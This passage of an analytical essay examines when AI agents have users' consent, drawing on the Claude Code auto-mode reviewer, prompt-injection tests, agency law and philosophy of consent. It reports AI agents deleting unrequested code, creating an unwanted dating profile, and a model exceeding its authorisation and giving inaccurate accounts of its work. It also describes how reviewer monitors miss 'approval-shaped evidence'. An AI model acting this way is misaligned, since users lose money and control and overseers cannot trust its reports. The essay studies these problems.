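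Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. It became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in an update dated 22 October. The user generally sees nothing when the second model allows an action. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

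Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which the agent could read files, and edit those within the project, without review. For riskier actions, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it had read. This was meant to stop the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and to keep out instructions an attacker might have hidden in a web page. The reviewer treated anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user said otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) did not authorise deleting them in bulk.

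However good the reviewer is, it can only judge whether something the user has already said covers the agent's next action, and it can't consent on the user's behalf.

Anthropic ran the reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and let 110 through, so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

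Anthropic chose the test and was assessing its own product, in a post announcing that the product would become the default. The post doesn't give the number of harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Some evidence comes from an earlier test on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, in which an early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.

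The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. An AI model also graded the harm.

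Human review looks a little better in Yan's experiment, where people who answered every prompt blocked about 60% of the excess acts. The two figures don't really conflict, since Yan's participants saw 18 plain descriptions of everyday acts, while Anthropic's testers saw commands, sometimes after dozens of others. Yan's results also show a limit to combining human and AI review. The AI model in that experiment referred all seven excess acts to the user, and every one that went ahead in that group went ahead because a person approved it.

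Acts that resemble what the user asked for are harder for an automated reviewer to judge. In its earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent trying to help had gone further than its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated the user's words as permitting more than they did. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent then overwrote the project's history. Anthropic calls such statements "approval-shaped evidence", and had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It warned that the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

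An attacker can also try to mislead the agent. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 attacks, ten times each, that used hidden instructions to turn an agent against its user. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so the test shows little about how much the reviewer helps. The results are more informative about the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer.

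### Permitted acts and the limits of the task

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do things the user never asked for. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well. No permission check would have stopped it, because the user had granted access to every project. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

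Suppose the user in the flight example allows card payments of up to $450. The $430 payment passes that check, but whether the purchase is within the scope of the task depends on the request, which was for a flight under $400. The payment system can enforce the $450 limit with arithmetic, but enforcing the $400 limit also requires interpreting what the user said.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. One reason it gave was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, put it (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and used outside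 tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which would make it harder for a user to find out afterwards that it had exceeded its authorisation.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to balance staying within the permitted scope against pushing through obstacles. In the flight request, for example, a persistent agent that finds no ticket for less than $400 will keep looking for a way to get the user on a plane, and the obvious way is to pay $30 more. The user meant the price limit as part of the task, but an agent trained to complete bookings may treat it as an obstacle.

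How well a model stays within its authorised scope can also depend on the test. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the earlier refusals. If a user refuses the $430 ticket and the agent buys one for $425 from another airline, it has followed only the narrowest reading of the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one act or a whole approach. Until agents offer that choice, it is sensible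 to read "no" as also covering acts the user would refuse for the same reason.

### What a click shows

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough measure of how much evidence an approval provides. Its testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had also approved every harmless command, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was harmless by only about 1.16 (1 ÷ 0.864). So if one command in 100 is dangerous, about one in 116 approved commands will be. After 50 prompts, testers were approving about 95% of the dangerous commands, which lowers the factor to about 1.05 and makes an approval almost no evidence that the user checked anything.

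A user who approves a prompt without reading it may still have consented. Suppose the screen shows a non-refundable ticket for $430 in plain words, and the user taps "approve" without reading because the last forty prompts were trivial. If consent is a state of mind, the user probably hasn't consented to this ticket, unless they had decided to accept whatever the agent proposed. On Bolinger's view, the tap can still give permission, as an accidental tap can.

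But her condition that the signal be reasonably easy to avoid is hard to meet when a prompt appears every ten seconds, and the company decides how often the agent asks. Her demand for a clearer signal when a mistake would be serious applies here too. A company that knows its users have stopped reading the prompts could ask them to type the price before the agent spends $430 of their money.

Careful reading doesn't help with an opaque prompt, which leaves out what the action will do. A user who approves "run setup.py" has consented to running that file, but if the file deletes their photographs, they haven't consented to that. A programmer who could easily have opened the file might be at fault for not looking, but most people couldn't have learned anything from it. Similarly, a user who approves "Submit this form?" hasn't consented to a non-refundable fare that the prompt didn't mention.

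Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat frequent approval as a sign of a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or deadlines. A signed payment mandate records an approval in a form that others can verify. It could prove that the user clicked, but not that they had read the terms.

Better prompts would make a user's approval more meaningful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files the agent altered, added or deleted, so the user judges the results instead of a line of code. On 112 routine tasks, users had fewer decisions to make and agents succeeded as often as before. Buying an airline ticket is harder to hold back this way once the agent has paid, so the prompt has to state the price and refund terms beforehand, and the agent has to ask rarely enough that the user still reads its prompts.

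## Inferring consent from behaviour, silence and past choices

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to see what his new AI agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP news report, the agent then made him a profile on MoltMatch, where agents look for romantic partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. Luo hadn't expected this. He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

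Luo didn't approve the profile beforehand, so if he consented, it was in some other way. Someone defending the agent could point out that he hadn't objected, which is an appeal to tacit consent. They could also point out that he had mentioned "other platforms", which is an appeal to what lawyers call implied authority, meaning authority that comes from the task and from earlier dealings. Or they could argue that a person looking for love would probably have said yes, but that is only a prediction that he would have approved.

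### When silence counts

People sometimes consent by saying nothing. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a company chairman who announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, with attendance mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented to the change and have to attend on Tuesday. Their tacit consent is as binding as spoken consent, since "tacit" describes only how they gave it.

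Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. The first three rule out silence that comes from not understanding the situation, not knowing the procedure or misjudging the time available. The other two ensure that the person could reasonably have objected. They would not be met if the chairman accepted objections only from members who performed a perfect back handspring, or had objectors thrown in prison. A member who stays quiet only because they are nervous about speaking up has still consented.

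The table shows how the conditions apply to a receipt the user never opened and a notice the user read an hour before the agent was due to buy the $430 ticket.

| Condition | Unopened receipt | Notice read before the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for their consent | No | Yes |
| There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object | No | Yes, if an hour is long enough and the notice explains how to stop the purchase |
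| The person knows when the period ends | No | Yes, if the notice gives the time |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Perhaps, but it is too late to stop the purchase | Yes, if it takes one tap |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences | Probably | Probably |

The unopened receipt fails at the first condition, and making it easier to object wouldn't help. Even if the user had opened it, an ordinary receipt reports a purchase without inviting objections or setting a deadline for them. (Silence after learning of an unauthorised purchase can still have legal effects, through the rules on adopting an agent's acts.)

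The advance notice can work only if the user reads it. An agent may be able to tell that a message reached a phone, or even appeared on the screen, but not whether anyone looked at it. Bolinger's view that people can consent by accident doesn't help the agent much here, because it covers only behaviour that people can reasonably avoid, and someone who is asleep can't avoid being silent.

Simmons makes one exception to his conditions, for a person who confirms that they meant their silence as consent. A user might do something similar in advance by telling the agent, "If you don't hear from me within an hour, go ahead." An unread notice is then less of a problem, because the permission comes from that earlier instruction and the notice only gives the user a chance to veto the purchase. A clause in the terms of service under which silence counts as approval is much weaker, since a user who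 never read it hasn't confirmed anything.

Other philosophers define consent more loosely, but it isn't clear that even their definitions would count silence after the unread receipt as consent. Joseph Raz thinks a person can consent without intending to take on a duty. In an example of his from *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, people enter a park only to enjoy it, knowing that everyone inside must follow certain rules. Raz still requires them to believe that what they do or don't do will change what another person may or must do. Someone who hasn't heard about a purchase has no such belief. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, goes further, defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. But he is writing about governments, which people generally know they have, so his definition may not extend to a purchase someone hasn't heard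 about.

### Acts that express consent and acts that only imply it

Simmons developed his conditions in reply to John Locke, who had argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or even travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government. A software company would be making a similar argument if it said that anyone who keeps using an agent consents to whatever the agent does. Simmons objects that consent has to be intentional, and that most people who use a road don't intend to consent to anything.

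He thinks Locke confused signs of consent, which express an intention to consent, with acts that merely imply it. An act can imply consent in three ways. It may be evidence that the person would have consented if asked. It may be pointless unless the person was ready to consent, like a long speech on why only an idiot would refuse. Or it may bind the person as if they had consented, but for a different reason. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions out of fairness to the other players, even without having agreed to them.

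All three can arise with the $430 ticket. A user who read about earlier overruns and didn't seem to mind would probably have approved this one. A user who has just complained that the agent wastes time asking about small overruns could hardly refuse without looking foolish. A user who takes the flight may owe the full fare because they accepted the benefit. But none of these users consented before the agent bought the ticket.

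Simmons also separates consent from approval. Approval is an attitude, and he thinks it has no effect on anyone's rights or obligations. A board member who hates Tuesday meetings but says nothing has consented. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary of one of his earlier articles, gives the example of someone who consents because they would be embarrassed to be the only one to object. Conversely, Luo might have been delighted by his profile without having consented to it.

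### What a task implies

A person who hands over a task rarely lists every step. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which US courts often cite, is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, meaning what the principal has conveyed through words or conduct.

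Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal directly told the agent to do, and implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to doing it. For example, an agent told to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol at the principal's expense.

In another of its examples, Adam has authority to buy first-edition gaming books for Paul. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, has slipped in a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept that clause, because a reasonable person wouldn't think an instruction to buy books covered it. In a similar real case, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

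By the same standard, a request to book a flight covers entering the passenger's name and choosing a seat if the airline requires one. It doesn't cover opening an airline credit card to get a discount, even if the discount would bring the fare below $400.

The Restatement also requires agents to follow lawful instructions, so implied authority stays within the limits the principal has set. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who has up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. and chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. Given recent problems with the mail, the choice is probably reasonable and therefore authorised. The user's flight request didn't mention refunds, so implied authority might cover a non-refundable fare. But the request did set a price limit, and the agent could read "under $400" as "around $400" only if it had some reason to, such as the user having said earlier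 that the limit was approximate.

Luo's instruction is harder to interpret. Taken literally, "other platforms" covers any website, but a reasonable person would more likely take it to mean places like Moltbook, where agents talk to one another. MoltMatch was also built for agents, and Luo has said he wanted to explore what his agent could do, so joining the site was perhaps within the instruction. It is much harder to argue that describing his character to strangers and choosing among them on his behalf were incidental to joining.

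Most of the Restatement's test concerns how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instructions. That part can also apply to instructions given to software, even though software isn't an agent in the legal sense and it may be a mistake to ask what it "reasonably believes". The answer depends on the information the agent had when it acted, so a user saying "fine" the next day doesn't make the agent's interpretation reasonable.

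The same kind of inference can take authority away. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An agent with access to the user's calendar should stop looking for flights to a conference if the calendar shows that the organisers have cancelled it.

### When earlier dealings widen authority

A principal can widen an agent's authority by going along with what the agent does. In *Central Surety & Insurance v. O. & S. Wholesale Co* (1937), an Arkansas court quoted the first Restatement's rule that acquiescence in a series of acts "indicates authorization to perform similar acts in the future". An Iowa court repeated the rule half a century later in *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank*.

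The courts don't apply this rule automatically. In the Arkansas case, a man named Holman had issued a binder, a temporary insurance contract. The other side argued that he had issued similar binders for ten years with the general agent's knowledge and consent. The court accepted the rule but disagreed with that reading of his testimony. In *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a Pennsylvania lender admitted that "in some cases" she had accepted loan repayments collected by Hetrick. The court held that this was not enough to establish his authority to collect others.

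An agent that overspent on three earlier trips would face similar difficulties in inferring consent to overspend again, even if the user had read the receipts. The earlier purchases are good evidence of consent only if they are similar to the new one. A user who accepted paying $12 extra for a refundable train ticket may not accept paying $30 extra for a non-refundable flight. And if the user has just asked again for a fare "under $400", that instruction is better evidence of what they want than what they accepted before.

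A further danger is that the agent treats each accepted overrun as a new limit. Suppose it starts at $400 and goes 10% over its current limit each time. The prices would be $440, $484, $532, $586 and $644, so the fifth purchase would cost 61% more than the original limit, even though the user never accepted a large increase at once. Measuring every overrun against the limit the user set would prevent this.

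### What the seller may believe

An agent with apparent authority can bind a principal because a third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorised. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that in both cases the belief must be traceable to the principal's conduct. Guidance from the New York State Bar Association (2020) accordingly directs jurors to look at dealings between the principal and the third party when deciding whether an agent had apparent authority.

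A company created this impression in *PanAmerican Operating v. Maud Smith Estate* (2013), a Texas dispute over an oil and gas lease. PanAmerican had hired Robert Wormser as an independent contractor to obtain leases. It gave him a company email address, a cubicle and a phone line, and its president knew he was negotiating with the estate's lawyer. Nobody told the lawyer that Wormser couldn't conclude a deal. PanAmerican denied his authority only after the price of oil had fallen sharply, and the court held the company to the lease.

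PanAmerican had relied on an earlier case in which a man used a company's email domain to obtain railway cars from a seller, and the company was not bound. The judge remarked that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president. The Texas court distinguished that case because PanAmerican had employed Wormser for this purpose and had given him much more than an email address.

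The Texas court also quoted the Restatement's rule that silence can count as a manifestation if a reasonable person would have spoken up to correct the impression it gave. This standard is looser than Simmons's, since it may bind a careless principal who never noticed what their silence implied. The rule does this to protect the person who relied on the silence.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell* (1871). Borrowers had made mortgage payments to Bostwick, who failed in business before passing the money on to the lender, Bronson. Bronson denied that Bostwick had authority to receive it. The court reasoned that if a principal has led others to believe in an agent's authority, "the author of the error must bear" any loss. Cancelling an agent's permission doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, because others may assume that the agent can go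 on doing the same kind of business until they learn otherwise.

In the flight example, the airline sees an account login, a saved card and the passenger's details, but not the $400 limit. If the user deliberately set up the agent to buy tickets through that account, their position is a little like PanAmerican's. If the agent found the password in an old email, the user has done much less to mislead the airline. A finding of apparent authority would not mean, in either case, that the user had agreed to pay $430.

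### Predicting the user's answer

A computer can also predict a person's new choices from past ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether a person would let an agent share a piece of data, such as a passport number, with a particular tool. The model is meant to spare users from constant prompts.

They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked each to train an imaginary assistant by answering questions about invented scenarios. Twenty of the questions were about permission to share data. For each item, participants could choose "always share", "share, but ask next time", "don't share, but ask next time" or "never share". A quarter of these questions included data that the task didn't need.

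The prediction system has two parts. A language model receives the person's earlier decisions, some demographic details and their attitudes to AI and privacy. A second program looks for participants who made similar choices and passes its most confident recommendations to the language model. The system correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions on questions held back from its training data.

About 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions to share, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 69% of the time. The system was right 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% of the time when it had their decisions from one to four earlier queries.

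When participants had refused to share something, the system wrongly predicted permission 15.2% of the time, which matters more than its average accuracy. Its most confident predictions were more accurate, with 94.4% correct, but they covered only 25.9% of the decisions, and people would have had to make the rest themselves.

Accuracy also depended on the person and the type of data. The system was right about every decision for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% of the time for one participant who was relaxed about sharing data for travel and health but not for shopping and finance. For payment details, which an agent needs to buy a ticket, the system was right 59.1% of the time. Most of those mistakes were cautious ones, because it predicted refusal in 87.5% of the cases where people had allowed sharing.

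The study has a more basic limitation as a test of whether agents can stop asking, because the researchers built and tested the system using only the "always" and "never" answers. For data that the tasks needed, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%, so in more than half of their answers they asked to be consulted next time. The 85.1% applies only to decisions that people were willing to automate, so it isn't evidence that the system could decide for them when they still wanted to be asked.

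The participants' answers were also sometimes unwise, and 97% of them agreed at least once to share something unnecessary. When they mistakenly thought a task needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat these mistakes.

### Why a correct prediction is not consent

A successful prediction shows that the user would have said yes. This is the first way Simmons says something can imply consent without expressing it. But the user hasn't done anything to give permission. Someone who takes a neighbour's car, knowing the neighbour would have lent it, has still taken it without asking.

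Even if the neighbour really would have agreed, they lost the chance to decide, and they were entitled to refuse for a poor reason or for none. Often very little is lost, and the neighbour may not even mind. In practice, though, nobody can tell beforehand which predictions are correct. Even among the confident predictions of Wu and colleagues, about one in 18 was wrong.

Even if consent is a state of mind, a user who is disposed to approve something has not necessarily consented to it, because being disposed to approve isn't the same as having decided. The user may never have thought about paying $430 for a ticket. Luo wanted to meet someone, but he couldn't have had an opinion about a profile he didn't know existed. His reaction also shows that a prediction can get the general wish right but the details wrong.

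Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, and that belief has to be based on what the principal has conveyed to it. The system built by Wu and colleagues bases its predictions partly on the choices of other people with similar tastes. Those choices, like local custom, may help an agent interpret the principal's instruction, but they can't replace it.

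Predictions of what a person would want matter more when the person can't be asked. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to consider what the patient would have wanted, but the emergency, not the prediction, justifies the treatment. Missing a cheap fare while the user is asleep is rarely serious enough to justify a purchase in the same way.

A user can also give an agent standing authorisation to act on its predictions, for example by telling it to share data whenever it is at least 90% confident that they would agree. The permission then comes from that instruction. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to accept or reject the system's decisions and to revoke permissions later.

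A user's behaviour, silence and past choices can't show that anyone else has consented. AFP found that one of MoltMatch's most popular profiles, under the name June Wu, used photos of June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) blames OpenClaw for using a real person's photos. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account with Chong's photos. Whoever was responsible, Chong had given no instructions, and her silence wasn't evidence of consent because she didn't know about the profile.

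### When asking is worth the cost

An agent can properly use predictions of the user's answer to decide when to interrupt them. Asking takes time, and it helps only if the user might refuse and would notice a reason to refuse.

Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve an act, *L* the loss if the agent carries out an act the user doesn't want, and *k* the cost of asking. Let *r* be the share of unwanted acts that a reviewer, usually the user, catches when asked. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the user always bears the cost *k* and also the loss from any unwanted acts that the reviewer misses, which comes to *k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

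*k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*

and this simplifies to

*r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*.

Suppose that asking costs $0.50, about a minute of a person's time at $30 an hour, and that the user would approve 97% of such acts. If the reviewer catches every unwanted act, asking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $0.50 ÷ 0.03, or about $17. If the reviewer catches only 14% of them, close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the threshold rises to about $119. The next table gives the thresholds for other invented values, with the cost of asking still at $0.50.

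| Probability of approval | Reviewer catches all unwanted acts | Reviewer catches 14% | Reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $50 | $357 | $1,000 |
| 97% | $17 | $119 | $333 |
| 70% | $1.67 | $12 | $33 |

The probability of approval has to be for the particular act. A user who approves 97% of an agent's requests overall may be much less likely to approve a fare above a limit they have just set. If the user wants the flight, the only possible loss is the extra $30. With a reviewer who catches 14%, asking isn't worthwhile at a 97% chance of approval, but it is at 70%. If the user doesn't want the ticket at all, the possible loss is $430, and the agent should ask at either probability.

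The formula assumes that the reviewer never refuses an act the user wants. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a share *f* of the wanted acts, each worth *B* to the user, asking costs an additional *fpB*. With a 1% error rate, a 97% chance of approval and a benefit of $50, this is about $0.49, which nearly doubles the cost of asking.

The reviewer's skill also changes, because people catch fewer problems as prompts pile up. A trivial question now can make the user less likely to notice an important one later, and the formula leaves out that effect. Taken alone, the formula also oddly implies that a company should ask less often if its users are bad at reviewing. Writing clearer prompts or keeping them for important decisions would usually be better, since both could help users catch more problems.

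Some losses, such as Luo's from an inaccurate dating profile, are hard to express in money. A company that picked a low figure could use the formula to justify never asking.

Even with accurate figures, a low expected loss under the formula doesn't give an agent permission to act. Suppose an agent is considering a $10 seat upgrade that the user would approve with 97% probability. The expected loss from buying it without asking is at most 30 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs to ask, but the agent still needs permission to buy it. The user could give that permission by setting a rule that allows extras of up to $10, and could reasonably use the formula to choose the limit.

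## Whether approval after the act can count as consent

In the flight example, the agent has already paid for the $430 ticket when the user sees the receipt and replies "fine". The reply may mean that the user won't complain, but it is less clear that it can make the purchase permitted, as a yes beforehand would have. Philosophers call this subsequent consent, and many think it isn't consent at all. The debate about it began with the case of parents and children.

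### The parent's wager

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), asks when people may restrict someone's freedom for that person's own good. Parents may restrict young children, who find it hard to put off a pleasure or judge their own interests. But Dworkin thinks a parent who does so is betting that the child will later see the restrictions were wise. He calls this "future-oriented consent", which is based on what the child will come to welcome.

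Dworkin doesn't extend the idea to adults. For them he relies on agreements made beforehand, such as Odysseus's order to his crew, and on what fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own bad decisions. He also distrusts the claim that someone who overrides an adult is only doing what the adult would do if fully rational. He would rather admit that overriding adults interferes with their freedom and then ask whether the interference is justified.

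Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on the idea. According to Donald Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, she counts consent after an interference if the person explicitly gives it, or is disposed to give it when asked or on learning some relevant fact. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter had ruled out consent gained by "warping" the person's preferences, or that depends on a logical error or missing information.

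The words "disposed to" make Carter's theory very broad. A user who never opened the receipt, but would have said "fine" if shown it, meets her condition without having approved anything. Correctly predicting that a user would approve is not the same as having their consent. The narrower claim, that actual approval can count as consent even when it comes after the act, is harder to dismiss.

Van De Veer attacked Carter's theory, as did the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff in 1994. Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, admits that most philosophers had dismissed the idea by the time he wrote. He answers every objection by looking for the same problem in prior consent. Since everyone accepts prior consent, he argues, a problem that affects both kinds can't be a reason to reject only subsequent consent. For example, one critic worried that people approve too easily afterwards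 because they forget the unpleasant parts of what happened to them. Chwang replies that people also agree too easily beforehand because they are too optimistic about what will happen.

### Gratitude, forgiveness and not minding

The simplest objection is that nobody can consent to something that is already over. Van De Veer finds it mysterious how, if a person has a right until they give it up, giving it up on Tuesday could mean that they didn't have it on Monday. A later decision would seem to have to change an earlier event.

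Chwang thinks part of the mystery comes from confusing consent with gratitude. Dworkin wrote about what the child will welcome, and Kasachkoff asked in the title of a paper whether gratitude makes paternalism okay. But people are grateful only for things they want, and they often consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant instead of their own.

People can also be glad of something without consenting to it. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks out a traveler, who therefore misses a plane that later explodes. The victim is glad to have missed the plane but can still demand compensation from the gang. In Chwang's, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and unknown to anyone, a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. The prank protected the owner from the scorpion, but the prankster still owes them for the wet belongings.

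Chwang thinks the person must not mind what was done, by which he means that they consider what happened and give up any right to press charges or demand compensation for it, even if they would rather it hadn't happened. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang didn't want to be cited, but he said he didn't mind. He wonders whether this attitude is what people ordinarily call forgiveness, since it seems odd to forgive a brother for a betrayal and also sue him for it, but he admits that his intuition here isn't strong.

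A user who never saw the receipt hasn't consented in Chwang's sense, because having no attitude at all isn't the same as not minding. The reply "fine" is harder to interpret. It could come from a user who has thought about the extra $30 and decided to let it go, which is what Chwang has in mind. It could also come from someone who is pleased with the departure time but still expects the $30 back, or from someone who minds a good deal but doesn't want to spend an hour on the phone to customer services.

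Chwang is surely right that a person can have this attitude after the event. But Van De Veer was puzzled by how having it later could affect whether the earlier act was permissible. Chwang answers this in his reply to another objection.

### When the approval never comes

Someone who acts in the hope of later approval may never get it. Van De Veer points out that the person expected to approve might be killed by lightning or a car first. If the act were permissible only with that approval, its permissibility would depend on luck.

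Chwang replies that the objection mixes up two ways people judge actions, by the facts and by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we judge by expectations, the lightning makes no difference, because the person had good reason to expect approval when they acted. Luck can also spoil prior consent if we judge by the facts, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation when the patient has refused.

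Chwang also uses the distinction to explain how later consent could give someone a power at an earlier time. He compares it to a bank loan, which a borrower can get today because of repayments they will make in the future. In his main example, which comes from John Stuart Mill, an officer sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn them, and pulls them back. Chwang says that if the facts are what matter, the officer is permitted to do this because the person will later consent to it.

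The two kinds of consent differ in that only prior consent can be checked before the act. If the facts are what matter, a surgeon who doubts that a patient agreed can ask. An agent relying on future approval has nothing to check, because the approval doesn't exist yet. Chwang accepts that later consent may be less certain in practice, but says this doesn't count against it in principle.

If expectations are what matter, his defence has a deeper problem. He concedes that on this reading authority comes from "the justified expectation of consent", not from consent itself. The user's reply, whether "fine" or angry, would then not affect whether the purchase was permissible, provided the agent had made a reasonable prediction. The agent would be relying on predicted approval, not on approval given afterwards. With prior consent, the expectation at least rests on something the person has done,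 such as signing a form, whereas an agent that expects later approval may have only a guess about the user's tastes.

The bridge example doesn't help Chwang much either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses the same case and argues that the rescue was right even if the person later condemns it, so long as the rescuer didn't know they would object. Their complaint only makes it wrong to interfere again. If later condemnation can't make the rescue wrong, later approval probably didn't make it right. A more plausible reason is that the person was in danger and there was no time to speak to them.

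### Approval that the agent helped to produce

Kasachkoff also asked what to say about people who keep changing their minds. Suppose the user says "fine" on Monday, then learns on Wednesday that the same seat had been on sale for $380. Chwang answers that people waver before an act too, and that their latest opinion isn't always the one that counts. A person who said no yesterday while sober may say yes today while drunk. He mentions the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary decision should prevail, but he doesn't claim to have a full solution. In the ticket case, Monday's reply looks like weak consent because the user lacked an important fact.

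A worse problem is that someone might cause the approval that is supposed to justify their act. A mad scientist could do something to a bystander and then brainwash them into accepting it. Chwang says the bystander's opinion before the brainwashing should count for more. This doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at how the approval came about. Approval doesn't count if its cause bypassed the person's ability to reason, and neither does consent given beforehand. He admits leaving the line between proper and improper causes vague.

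An AI agent doesn't need to brainwash anyone to affect what the user thinks of a purchase, because it usually writes the report on which the user bases that opinion. Compare two reports on the same ticket:

- "Your flight is booked! I found a great departure time for $430."
- "You asked for a flight under $400. I bought one for $430, and the airline won't refund it. There was another at $385 with one stop."

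Everything in the shorter report may be true, and a busy user could easily reply "great", but the report leaves out the limit, the refund terms and the cheaper flight, the facts most likely to make the user object. Carter's thesis would be a reason to discount the approval, because the approval depends on the user not having this information. Chwang could discount it too, since he says a person's better-informed attitude should perhaps carry more weight.

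A false report is worse. If Geoffrey Fowler had replied "fine" when Operator told him the wrong total for his eggs, he would have approved a purchase at that price, which never took place.

If a company trains an agent on whether users approve of its purchases afterwards, it rewards reports that win quick approval as well as purchases that deserve approval. A company that wants later approval to be meaningful would do better to decide for itself what the reports must contain. It could require each one to state the original instruction, any departure from it, the alternatives the agent found and what the user can still reverse.

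Even with a complete report, the user no longer has the choice they had before the purchase. Suppose the trip is worth $200 to the user. They would refuse to pay $430 for it if asked beforehand, but once the airline won't return the money, they would keep the ticket, because a trip worth $200 is better than nothing. Keeping the ticket therefore doesn't show that they would have bought it, or that they have given up a claim against the company. Chwang can't answer this objection by pointing to similar defects in prior consent, because the difference doesn't come from poor memory or manipulation.

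### People who had already said no

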